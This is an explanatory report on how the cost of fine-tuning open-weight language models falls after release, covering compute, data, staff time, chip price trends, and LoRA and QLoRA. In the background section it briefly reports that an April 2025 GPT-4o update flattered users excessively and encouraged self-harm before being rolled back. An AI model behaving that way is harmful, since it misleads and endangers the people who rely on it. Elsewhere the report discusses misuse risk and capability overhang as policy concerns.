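# How the cost of fine-tuning a released AI model falls over the years after its release

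## Background: what improving a released model costs

A large language model consists mainly of its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to a user's input. A developer sets them by training the model on enormous amounts of text. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. People often loosely call such models "open source", but most of their developers hold back the training code and data, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*. Someone who only wants to make the model better at something can manage without either, because fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) starts from the weights that the expensive initial training produced.

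Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put typical fine-tuning costs below 1% of the original training cost. That figure predates heavy spending on teaching models to reason, and some of the costs below are much higher. It also applies to a single point in time. After release, a model's weights stay the same, but chips, training methods and the prices of other models that can serve as teachers change.

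A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it, a limitation that *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes as "no undo button". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. The company had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Hosting sites can take down their own copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual users, but anyone who has saved the file can keep it, train it and post it elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people switch.

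### Ways to improve a model after release

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate written examples. For mathematics, an example might be a problem with a line-by-line solution, which a person or another model has to write. The model reads text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each token that comes next in the solution.

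In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at each problem instead of from example solutions. It usually makes several attempts, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics, the scorer can simply check the final answer against a known one.

In distillation, one model, the teacher, helps train another, the student. The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning of the student on text the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and the teacher grades each token by giving its own probability for that token. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compares two arms that differ only in which model writes the text. The methods can also be combined, as in those experiments, where the teachers were first trained with supervised fine-tuning and then, where it applied, with reinforcement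 learning.

Any of these methods can change all the weights or, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), only a small set of added ones, which saves memory.

### The bill

The cost of an improvement has three parts: computing for the training run that works, teacher output or other data, and staff time including the failed runs along the way. Write K, D and S for these at the time of release. Each changes at its own pace, so each gets its own yearly multiplier (0.5 for a part that halves every year, 1 for one that stands still, above 1 for one that rises). The cost t years after release is then

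C(t) = K × kᵗ + D × dᵗ + S × sᵗ

Which expenses count under each heading is partly a matter of convention. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for counting everything a project spends, including discarded runs, dataset creation and the training of teacher models, but not open resources that a developer gets free from others. As a cautionary example, they cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported a cost of under $6 million without counting the teacher model. They were writing for regulators, and they exclude human labour. The equation includes labour because it may well be the largest expense for a small team fine-tuning somebody else's model. It follows their rule on free resources by counting the released weights, and any dataset that someone else has already posted, as zero.

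### Computing

Engineers count training work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a chip. When a model reads one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working back through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about 4 more. Full training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. (The rule ignores some work that grows with the length of the text, and for models that use only part of their parameters on each token, only the active part counts.)

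Take a model with 32 billion parameters, a common size for open-weight releases, and train it on 1 billion tokens:

6 × 32,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 = 1.92 × 10²⁰ FLOP

An H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip that much of the field still uses as its unit of compute, sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in a well-run job, or around 40% of its rated peak. The run takes 480,000 chip-seconds, or about 133 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip used for an hour). It would finish in under 17 hours on a rented machine with eight H100s. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour on 16 October 2026, so the run would cost about $365. At that week's median advertised rate of $3.53, it would cost about $470. A badly configured job that runs at half the speed would cost twice as much.

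Training a model to imitate worked solutions takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Reinforcement learning takes more compute because the model must also generate its own training text, which adds about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and because it makes many attempts at each problem. *MENTOR* (2025), which trained small models to use software tools, used ten attempts per problem. At 8 FLOP each, ten attempts take 80 FLOP per parameter for each token of answer length, roughly thirteen times the 6 FLOP needed to train on one worked solution of the same length. The true cost ratio is probably higher, since chips generate text less efficiently than they process existing text.

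Compute figures from real projects show a similar pattern. *R2-Write* (2026) lists 40 GPU-hours of supervised fine-tuning and 580 of reinforcement learning, on older A100 chips, for a small model that learned to revise its own prose. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports running 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train one reasoning model and about 80 hours to train its successor, or some 101,000 and 41,000 GPU-hours. Creating the written training examples took 5,000 GPU-hours.

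On-policy distillation also requires the teacher model to process everything the student model generates. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) estimates that it takes far more compute per prompt than imitating stored text, counting sampling, both models' probability calculations and the weight updates. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026), 100 training steps for a student of 1.7 billion parameters took between 5.0 and 173.3 H100-hours, depending on the variant. In the variant that used the least compute, the student generated text and the teacher scored it only once, before training began. In the one that used the most, the two models took turns generating text throughout training. A hundred steps may not teach the student the same amount under each variant, so these figures are a poor guide to how much improvement each variant yields per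 H100-hour.

### Teacher output and other data

Suppose a teacher model writes the billion tokens for the worked example at an illustrative $1 per million. The text costs $1,000, almost three times as much as the training. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on it once costs about 37 cents per million tokens, so the teacher's text is the larger expense whenever it costs more than that. Teacher prices have changed a great deal, mostly downwards. The team can also train on the same text several times while paying for it only once, and after three passes the computing costs about $1,100, more than the text. If the team publishes the text, the next team can use it for free.

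Data and computing can substitute for each other, sometimes at a large saving. *Rec-R1* (2025), a study of recommendation systems, reports that supervised fine-tuning on examples from GPT-4o cost about $15.60 in all, while 210 seconds of reinforcement learning on two A100s matched the result for $0.48. Reinforcement learning was cheaper here, despite the thirteenfold penalty above, because it needed no teacher and the task came with an automatic score. It is much less attractive where no cheap and reliable score exists. Generating data can also take a lot of computing. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the developers of Olmo 3, a fully open family of models, used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a US government supercomputer to generate synthetic training text. The final training runs took about 1.49 million GPU-hours on different chips. The chips differ too much for a direct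 comparison, but generating the data was clearly a major part of the work.

### Staff time and failed runs

The $365 covers only one successful run. Other runs usually fail first, and some researchers now report the compute for the whole project. *LinMix* (2026) used about 34,000 GPU-hours for its reported experiments and about 51,000 in total, including preliminary work and failed jobs. *DeepLoop* (2026) used about 3,700 GPU-hours for its reported runs and about 7,000 more for unreported exploration. The totals are 1.5 and 2.9 times the compute for the reported work. At those ratios, the $365 in the worked example would become about $550 to $1,060.

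The multiplier can be much higher when the successful run is small. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) describes a project to stop code-completion models from inventing code that doesn't exist. A typical fine-tuning run took about an hour on eight H100s, or about 8 GPU-hours. The project submitted 554 jobs and used about 1,100 GPU-hours, nearly half of them to test the results.

All three were research projects meant to find a method or compare several, so a team that copies a published recipe should need far fewer attempts. The researchers on the hallucination project, for example, ended up with a reduced recipe that reached nearly the same scores at about half the total cost. Large and experienced teams still spend money on trial and error. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the model's developers ran each stage of training after the main one several times to find good settings, and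 lost at least a day of a five-day reinforcement learning run to instability.

The equation groups failed runs with staff time because the two tend to rise and fall together. Skilled staff waste fewer runs, and a recipe that works the first time saves money on both wages and chips.

### How the parts fall at different speeds

The computing multiplier k is the product of two others, one for the FLOP the improvement requires and one for the price of a FLOP. If better methods cut the FLOP required by 40% a year and the price drops by 20%, k is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. If rental prices instead rise by 10%, k is 0.6 × 1.1, or 0.66, so the computing cost of the improvement still falls.

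The three parts of the bill add rather than multiply, so a single rate of decline would not capture how the total changes. The table starts with the worked example, adds a round $4,000 for staff time and failed runs (about a week of skilled work), and applies placeholder multipliers chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Part of the bill | At release | Yearly multiplier | Three years later |
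|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $365 | 0.5 | $46 |
| Teacher output | $1,000 | 0.2 | $8 |
| Staff time and failed runs | $4,000 | 1 | $4,000 |
| Total | $5,365 | | $4,054 |

After three years, the cost of computing has fallen eightfold and the cost of teacher output more than a hundredfold, but the total has fallen by only a quarter. It drops by 18% in the first year, 6% in the second and 2% in the third, because staff costs stay constant and make up a growing share of it. With a staff multiplier of 0.5, the three-year total would be about $550. For a hobbyist who doesn't count the cost of their own time and whose runs all work, the bill falls from $1,365 to $54. A forecast of this cost therefore depends heavily on whether skilled work gets cheaper and whether the person paying counts it.

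### The same improvement, and three different costs

Comparing costs between years requires pricing the same improvement each time, meaning a fixed gain on a fixed test for a fixed released model. An example is raising one particular 32-billion-parameter model from 60% to 75% on one set of competition mathematics problems. The scoring conditions have to stay fixed too. Many current models score higher if they may write more before answering, so raising that limit between years would look like cheaper training, as would test problems leaking into the training data. Some gains may be impossible to price in the year of release because no method for achieving them is known yet.

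With the object fixed, three costs are still easy to mix up:

- the cost of improving this model, which is what C(t) measures;
- the cost of training an equally able model from scratch;
- the cost of obtaining equal ability by any route, including downloading or renting a newer model.

Building a model can cost orders of magnitude more than improving it. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which *Olmo 3* prices at $2.75 million, at $2 per GPU-hour. That is nearly 1.4 million GPU-hours, about ten thousand times the 133 in the worked example. But improving a model can also take a lot of compute. After releasing the model, its developers continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the result as Olmo 3.1. That works out to about 113,000 GPU-hours, or 11% of the roughly 1.05 million used in the main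 training run, well above the 1% of 2023.

Davidson and colleagues measure an improvement to a trained model by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the original training compute to get the same benefit. The gain exceeded 5 for most of the techniques they surveyed and 20 for some. If a technique costs 1% as much as the original training and has a gain of 5, training a model from scratch to reach the same score would cost several hundred times as much as using the technique. Their estimates were non-experimental and the gain varies by task, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

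The costs also fall for different reasons. Software progress, the yearly decline in the computing needed to reach a given capability, directly lowers the cost of training from scratch, but the rate measured there may not hold for fine-tuning an old model. The any-route cost can drop suddenly when another developer publishes a model that already has the ability. It can never exceed either of the other two, because both methods count as routes.

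### Why the later years count

Tests before release measure what people can do with the model at that day's prices. A developer who keeps the weights private can repeat the tests later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan to test more often, or to change its alert thresholds, if progress reduces its "safety buffer", the margin it leaves for later improvements. A developer who has published the weights can also repeat the tests, but can no longer withdraw the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore hold that a comparison at release does not settle how much harm might follow. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what a model showed in its first safety tests and what later improvements bring out.

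Suppose an improvement costs $100,000 on release day and that cost halves each year. It would cost $12,500 by year three and about $3,100 by year five, so an improvement that once required a company's budget could be paid for from an individual's savings. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists financial capacity and time horizon among six attributes by which developers should describe possible misusers before a release. When costs fall, someone with little money and a long time horizon can wait until they can afford the improvement. So can a clinic that wants better medical notes or a group adapting a model to a minority language, and most of the benefit to them comes in the later years.

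One reason not to look so far ahead is that the model may be obsolete by then. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that pace holds, a newer free model will usually offer by year three whatever an old one could reach through fine-tuning. This is a serious concern for a single release, and it is why the any-route cost should be kept separate, because the old weights add little where that cost is already low. The concern matters less for a developer near the frontier, whose own release may be what makes the ability cheap for everyone else. It also doesn't cover a series of releases that each add only slightly to what was already available, since Bengio and colleagues warn that such increments can compound into a substantial rise in total risk.

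## 2006 to 2025: how fast chips became cheaper per operation

The price of a FLOP has a longer record than any other part of the cost of fine-tuning. Analysts usually track it as price-performance, the computing speed per dollar spent on chips. When price-performance doubles, the chips needed to do the same training run in the same time cost half as much.

In 2022 the research organisation Epoch AI assembled prices and peak speeds for 470 graphics processing units (GPUs) that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. Most AI training now runs on GPUs. Peak speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across all the chips (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72) and every 2.07 years across the 26 that researchers commonly used for machine learning. At these rates, peak speed per dollar grows by a factor of 2^(3/2.46), or 2.3, over three years for all chips and 2^(3/2.07), or 2.7, for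 the machine-learning ones. Over five years the factors are 4.1 and 5.3.

Epoch's analysts trusted the slower figure more and settled on about 2.5 years. The faster figure was based on only 26 chips, and its interval ran from 1.54 to 3.13 years, which includes the slower trend. They also suspected that part of the difference came from laboratories with growing budgets moving from mediocre chips to good ones, which raises the average even if no chip has improved.

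### What buyers got from 2023 to 2025

Epoch's 2026 estimate starts from sales. For each quarter from the beginning of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI multiplied the peak speed of each of 24 chip types by the number sold, added up the results and divided by what buyers had paid:

performance per dollar = Σ (speed × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

A chip that accounts for half of a quarter's spending therefore counts for half of the average, whereas the 2022 study gave an obscure GPU as much weight as a bestseller. The new measure rose by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave that rate in November 2026. The last column of the table applies each trend to the $365 training run from the worked example, and generously assumes that rents follow purchase prices.

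| Trend | Growth per year | Factor after 3 years | Factor after 5 years | The $365 run after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 470 GPUs, 2006 to 2021 | 33% | 2.3 | 4.1 | $89 |
| Machine-learning GPUs, 2006 to 2021 | 40% | 2.7 | 5.3 | $68 |
| AI chips bought 2023 to 2025 | 49% | 3.3 | 7.3 | $50 |
| The same, low end of interval | 36% | 2.5 | 4.7 | $78 |
| The same, high end of interval | 66% | 4.6 | 12.6 | $29 |

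Growth ran at about 6% a year until mid-2024, then the average roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched from the H100 to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. It never stayed close to 49% for long. A buyer who stayed with the H100 would have missed nearly all of the improvement. Epoch rates every chip against an H100 at its 2025 price, and on that scale the H100 rose from 0.80 to 1.00 in three years, as its estimated price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 while other prices rose. The first Blackwell version, the GB200, rates about 1.75, and its successor, the GB300, about 2.3.

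The average rose a little without any technical progress because spending shifted away from the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to meet US export limits. The H20 rates only 0.32, and its share of all spending fell from about a tenth in early 2025 to almost none by the autumn.

Still, cost-effectiveness also improved by an average of about 49% a year over the nine years from 2016, so the figure doesn't just reflect three unusual years. Epoch estimates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2016.

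### Peak speed and real speed

All of these speeds are peak figures from specification sheets. Real training typically reaches 20% to 70% of the peak, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). This would not affect the trend if the fraction stayed constant, but much of the extra peak speed of new chips comes from arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits, which not every training job can use.

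Halving the number of bits used for each number usually doubles a chip's speed. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) use this to discount Nvidia's claim of a thousandfold gain in eight years, which compares 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 with 4-bit arithmetic in 2024. Numbers can't keep getting shorter, so this source of growth will run out. Epoch's measure mostly avoids the problem by multiplying operations per second by bits per number, so halving the bits and doubling the speed leaves the score unchanged. The GB300 is an exception because, according to Nvidia, its 4-bit speed is three times its 8-bit speed, compared with twice for the GB200. If Epoch scores each chip in its best format, as the US export rules behind the measure do, that counts as a 50% gain, but only teams that can train in 4 bits will benefit.

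MLPerf, an industry benchmark, measures how long a system takes to train a fixed model to a fixed quality. One of its tests uses LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Nvidia completed this test in 27.93 minutes with eight H100s and 11.14 minutes with eight Blackwell chips, or 3.7 GPU-hours against 1.5. Renting Blackwell chips is therefore cheaper for this job if they cost less than 2.5 times as much per hour as H100s. The H100 time came from an earlier round of the benchmark, with older software, so software improvements probably account for some of the 2.5-fold speedup.

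The step from GB200 to GB300 looks much weaker on the same test. In *MLPerf Training v5.1*, the cloud company Lambda reports fine-tuning 1.27 times as fast as the best earlier GB200 entry, and credits the hardware with a factor of 1.12 and newer software with 1.13. Epoch's ratings imply that a GB300 costs about 13% more than a GB200 (50% more peak speed, but only 32% more per dollar). On those figures, the higher price cancels the hardware gain, so the new chip provides no more fine-tuning per dollar. That conclusion may be premature, because Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, on the June 2026 round, reports GB300 systems training up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200 systems, helped by 4-bit methods. Software took time to make use of the chip's rated speed, and small teams usually get such software later than Nvidia's own engineers.

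The ratings of chips that cloud companies design for themselves need a larger downward adjustment. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 and Amazon's Trainium2 scores 4.4, far above any Nvidia chip, but Epoch prices them near what the two companies pay their manufacturers. *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (Ford and King, 2026) reports that Nvidia's gross margin is 75%. Priced at production cost, Nvidia's chips would score roughly four times as high, and the GB300 would beat both the TPU v6e and Trainium2. Outside customers who rent a TPU also pay Google's margin.

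### Memory improved much more slowly

Del Sozzo and colleagues also show that chips have improved unevenly. Across 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, from the mid-2000s to 2025, 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth (the rate at which the chip can read its memory) each took roughly 3.3 years to double. Launch prices also rose, so the gains per dollar were smaller. Per dollar, arithmetic speed grew by 40.8% a year, memory size by 9.0% and bandwidth by 7.8%. At those rates, a dollar buys 5.5 times as much arithmetic speed after five years, but only about 1.5 times as much memory.

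The per-dollar figures are less certain because large customers negotiate their prices privately, and the team had to leave out about a third of the chips for lack of a usable price. But the gap between memory and speed is far too wide for these problems to explain. Epoch's 2023 study of 47 AI chips also found a gap, with memory size doubling every 4 years and speed every 2.3 years.

Memory matters for fine-tuning because a chip has to hold a model before it can train it. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the 32-billion-parameter model of the worked example fills 64 gigabytes. Full training also stores a correction for each parameter and running averages of past corrections, which in a common set-up brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 512 gigabytes. The run needs only 133 GPU-hours of arithmetic, which a single H100 could do in under a week, but each H100 has 80 gigabytes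 of memory, so the run needs at least seven of them. Nvidia's B300 chip of 2025 has 270 gigabytes, so the run would need two. Data that doesn't fit can go into the computer's ordinary memory, but this makes training much slower.

This is less of an obstacle for a renter, since eight chips for 17 hours cost about the same as one chip for 133. It is worst for someone who owns one graphics card and wants to use it at home. Memory also affects speed, even on rented machines. Nvidia attributes part of Blackwell's lead in the Llama test to fitting the whole model on one chip, so the chips don't have to exchange pieces of it. Blackwell's lead falls from 2.5 times to 2.1 times in Nvidia's later timings, which compare it with the H200, a chip with the same processor as the H100 but more memory.

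Bandwidth matters most when the model writes its own training text, as in reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. To produce a token, the chip has to read all the active weights from memory. An H100 reads about 3.3 terabytes per second, enough to read 64 gigabytes of weights about 50 times a second. Each read can serve many attempts at once, but only as many as fit in the remaining memory. Cheaper arithmetic alone therefore reduces the cost of these methods less than the cost of training on stored examples, and a forecast that applies the 49% to both will probably underestimate the cost of reinforcement learning.

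### Progress in steps

Extending the latest trend by three years would have given a factor of 1.2 in mid-2024, after more than a year of growth at 6%, and a factor of 8 a year later, after a doubling. The actual factor from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025 was about 2.5. That is 40% a year between the end points, less than the 49% of the fitted line, because growth came in steps and the rate depends heavily on where they fall within the period.

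Epoch's interval of 36% to 66% reflects the scatter of twelve quarterly figures that contain one large change of chip generation, and it doesn't indicate when the next change will come or how large it will be. In Epoch's quarterly table, the average rose by only about 2.5% in the last quarter of 2025, when Blackwell chips already made up most purchases.

Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, reports Nvidia's claim that a rack of Vera Rubin chips, the successor to Blackwell, generates text at about one-tenth of the GB200's cost per token. If reinforcement learning benefited equally, the gain would exceed the total gain from 2023 to 2025. However, this is a manufacturer's figure for running models. Ford and King report that servers with Nvidia's AI chips, including Vera Rubin, will in many cases cost over 15% more from early 2027 because memory has become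 so expensive. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. A 15% price rise cancels about four months of progress at the 49% rate.

For purchased chips, a 4- to 7-fold fall in cost per operation over five years is a reasonable estimate from the record, because several generation changes average out over that time. Over three years, the fall depends more on whether the period includes one or two big generation changes than on which published trend a forecaster uses.

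### Buying and renting

Most people who fine-tune a released model rent data-centre chips rather than buy them, and the purchase price is only part of the rent. Series based on purchase prices leave out electricity, cooling and infrastructure, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) points out for a similar series. An H100 bought for $26,000 and used continuously for two years comes to $1.48 an hour, but renters were paying $2.74 in October 2026. The difference has to cover the rest of the server, its power, its idle hours and the owner's profit, none of which follows the trend in chip price per operation.

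Better chips should in principle push down the rent of older ones. If a Blackwell chip does 2.5 times as much work as an H100, nobody with a choice would pay more than 40% of its rent for an H100. But this holds only while there are spare chips, and rents rose in 2026. Rent also depends on the length of the contract. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes separate price indices for terms from on-demand use to five years, so a small team that needs a machine for one weekend is in a different market from a company that reserves a thousand.

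The trend in data-centre chips also doesn't apply to hobbyists who buy gaming cards. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported in early November that consumer graphics cards had become 35% more expensive in three months. TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026) reported that in September the cheapest RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, cost over €5,200 in Germany, about 2.5 times its list price. At that price the card delivers 40% of the speed per euro that it offered at list price, which wipes out more than three years of progress at the 2006 to 2021 rate.

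## 2021 to 2023: fine-tuning moves onto small machines

An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, and full training of the 32-billion-parameter model in the worked example needs about 512 gigabytes. Memory per dollar has grown by about 9% a year, so closing that gap with better chips alone would take roughly 32 years. Two new methods closed it between 2021 and 2023. LoRA reduced the number of parameters that training has to change, and QLoRA stored the rest of the model in about a quarter of the space.

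### How LoRA works

Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices, which are tables of numbers that the model multiplies by its input. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers. A matrix that turns one such list into another of the same length has 12,288 × 12,288 entries, or about 151 million, and full fine-tuning can change all of them.

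Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, suspected that the change a new task requires is much simpler than the matrix itself. They left W as it was and added two thin matrices, A and B:

output = W × input + B × A × input

A reduces the 12,288 numbers to r numbers, and B expands those back to 12,288. The number r is the rank, which gives low-rank adaptation its name. At r = 4, A and B have 49,152 entries each, or 98,304 together, about 1,500 times fewer than W. But the model loses some flexibility, because everything A and B add has to pass through four numbers.

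B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly like the released one. Each training step then adjusts A and B and leaves W unchanged. When training ends, the user can either add B × A to W, which gives a model the same size and speed as the original, or save A and B as a separate file. For GPT-3, with pairs on two of the matrices in each layer, that file was 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the whole model. Anyone who already has the base model can download a file that size in seconds.

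Freezing a weight saves memory because training then stores only the weight itself, which takes 2 bytes instead of the usual 16. *ZeRO* (2019) itemises the 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 4 each for two running averages computed from past gradients.

### How QLoRA works

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduced those 2 bytes to about half a byte through quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits. The method uses 4 bits, which allow only 16 values. It divides the weights into blocks of 64, scales each block to the same range and rounds each weight to the nearest of the 16 values. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, so these values are closer together near zero, where most of the weights are.

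Each block also needs a scaling constant, which would add half a bit per weight. QLoRA compresses these constants too, bringing the total to about 4.13 bits per weight. The chip converts each stored weight back to 16 bits before calculating with it. The added LoRA matrices stay at 16 bits, and training them also helps correct the rounding errors.

The evidence that QLoRA's 4-bit storage loses no accuracy is weaker for large models than for small ones. Dettmers and colleagues compared QLoRA with full fine-tuning only on models of up to 3 billion parameters, where the scores matched. For models of 7 to 65 billion, they compared it with 16-bit LoRA on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and the averages were 53.1% and 53.0% respectively. But the largest model scored 63.4% before training and between 61.8% and 63.9% afterwards, so its results are little evidence that 4-bit storage preserves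 the gains from training. The smallest model provides better evidence because its scores rose more. On the better of two datasets, it went from 35.1% to 45.6% with 16-bit storage and to 44.5% with 4-bit storage, which kept about nine-tenths of the gain. On the other dataset, the 4-bit version scored slightly higher than the 16-bit version.

### Memory for a 70-billion-parameter model

The table assumes an adapter (the added LoRA matrices) of 200 million parameters at 16 bytes per parameter, or about 3 gigabytes. The last column gives the cost of a run on 1 billion tokens at the October 2026 rent of $2.74 per H100-hour.

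| Method | Calculation | Memory | H100s needed (80 GB each) | FLOP per parameter per token | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 70 billion × 16 bytes | 1,120 GB | 14 | 6 | $800 |
| LoRA | 70 billion × 2 bytes + adapter | 143 GB | 2 | just over 4 | $535 |
| QLoRA | 70 billion × 4.13 bits + adapter | 39 GB | 1 | just over 4, plus conversion | $535 or slightly more |

These figures are minimums, because training also has to hold intermediate results in memory, and these grow with the length of the texts and how many the model processes at once. *FinLoRA* (2024), a study of models for financial tasks, measured 42.8 gigabytes for a 4-bit run on a 70-billion-parameter model. Spheron, a company that rents out chips, estimates 159 gigabytes for LoRA and 52 for QLoRA.

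The memory needed for full fine-tuning depends on the set-up. Dettmers and colleagues give over 780 gigabytes for a 65-billion-parameter model, or 12 bytes per parameter. At that rate, a 70-billion-parameter model would need eleven H100s. Hu and colleagues used 1.2 terabytes to fully fine-tune GPT-3, which is only about 7 bytes per parameter. Because they started from this lower figure, they reported a threefold reduction in memory from LoRA, while the table shows almost eightfold.

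A model that needs only 39 gigabytes plus working space no longer requires a data-centre chip. In March 2024 the company Answer.AI released software that trains a 70-billion-parameter model on two gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each (*You can now train a 70b language model at home*, 2024). The data company Snowflake fitted Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of its time, onto a single machine with eight H100s by combining LoRA with 8-bit storage and moving some of the parameters into the computer's ordinary memory. Full training would have taken 6.5 terabytes of memory, or more than eighty H100s.

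### Why the computing bill fell much less

LoRA reduced the arithmetic by only about a third, because the frozen weights are still needed for most of it. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) calculates the saving for a square matrix with N rows and columns. For each token, full training uses the matrix in three operations, each taking N² multiplications and additions: computing the output, passing the error back to earlier layers, and calculating how each weight should change. LoRA skips only the last of these. It adds 6 × N × r for its own two matrices, which is tiny as long as r is much smaller than N. The total therefore falls from 3N² to slightly more than 2N².

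LoRA lowers the computing cost of the 32-billion-parameter worked example from $365 to about $245. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured an increase in training speed from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second per chip, which shortens a run by only a quarter. The saving is smaller for reinforcement learning because generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter with or without LoRA, so the total falls from about 8 to about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token.

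Some ways of saving memory add arithmetic. A common one is to discard most of the intermediate results and recalculate them when the training step needs them. *ZeRO* gives the example of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where this cuts the memory used by intermediate results from 60 gigabytes to about 8 but adds a third more computing. A LoRA run that recomputes all its intermediate results takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, as much as full training without recomputation.

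A small machine can therefore fine-tune a model, but it may take a very long time. Dettmers and colleagues estimated that an iPhone 12 could fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on 3 million tokens a night while charging. At that rate, a billion tokens would take 333 nights. In the worked example, a gaming card with a fifth of an H100's actual speed would take about eighteen days, compared with eleven hours for a rented machine with eight H100s.

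The two methods matter most to people who own a graphics card or cannot rent one, because they cut a renter's bill by only about a third. Training at home also bypasses cloud companies, which can at least identify their customers.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

LoRA's savings don't help if it improves a model less than full fine-tuning does. Thinking Machines Lab, which sells fine-tuning as a service and so has an interest in the answer, tested LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. It tried a range of learning rates (the size of each training step) for every set-up, so that a badly chosen rate would not be mistaken for a weakness of LoRA.

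On small and medium-sized sets of instructions and worked reasoning, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning and ended at the same level. With more data, learning slowed once the adapter ran out of capacity, which happened sooner at low ranks. The company offers a rough way to predict how much capacity an adapter needs. Models can store about 2 bits per parameter, and typical text contains about 1 bit per token that the model doesn't already predict, so memorising the billion tokens of the worked example would take an adapter of about 500 million parameters. This is an upper limit, because learning a skill doesn't require memorising every example. Even an adapter of that size would need only 8 gigabytes of memory to train.

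LoRA also fell behind full fine-tuning when each training step averaged over many examples, and a higher rank didn't help. Big organisations use these large batches to keep hundreds of chips busy, so the problem matters less to a small team. LoRA did worse, too, when applied only to the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. Adapters of the same size did better on the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the parameters. Hu and colleagues had limited their experiments to the attention layers, which may explain some of the disappointing results that others had with LoRA.

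In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, because each attempt, often thousands of tokens long, receives a single score and so provides only roughly one bit of information. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which provides about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters, far more than it needs to store that information. Thinking Machines Lab predicts that LoRA could also reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million attempts, but it did not run that experiment.

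These results come from one company and from models far smaller than the largest open-weight ones, but they cover the kind of run that a small team would do. The best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, so a team can start from a known value and have fewer failed runs. Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, has a guide called *LoRA Without Regret* with instructions for reproducing the results.

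### Wider access and misuse

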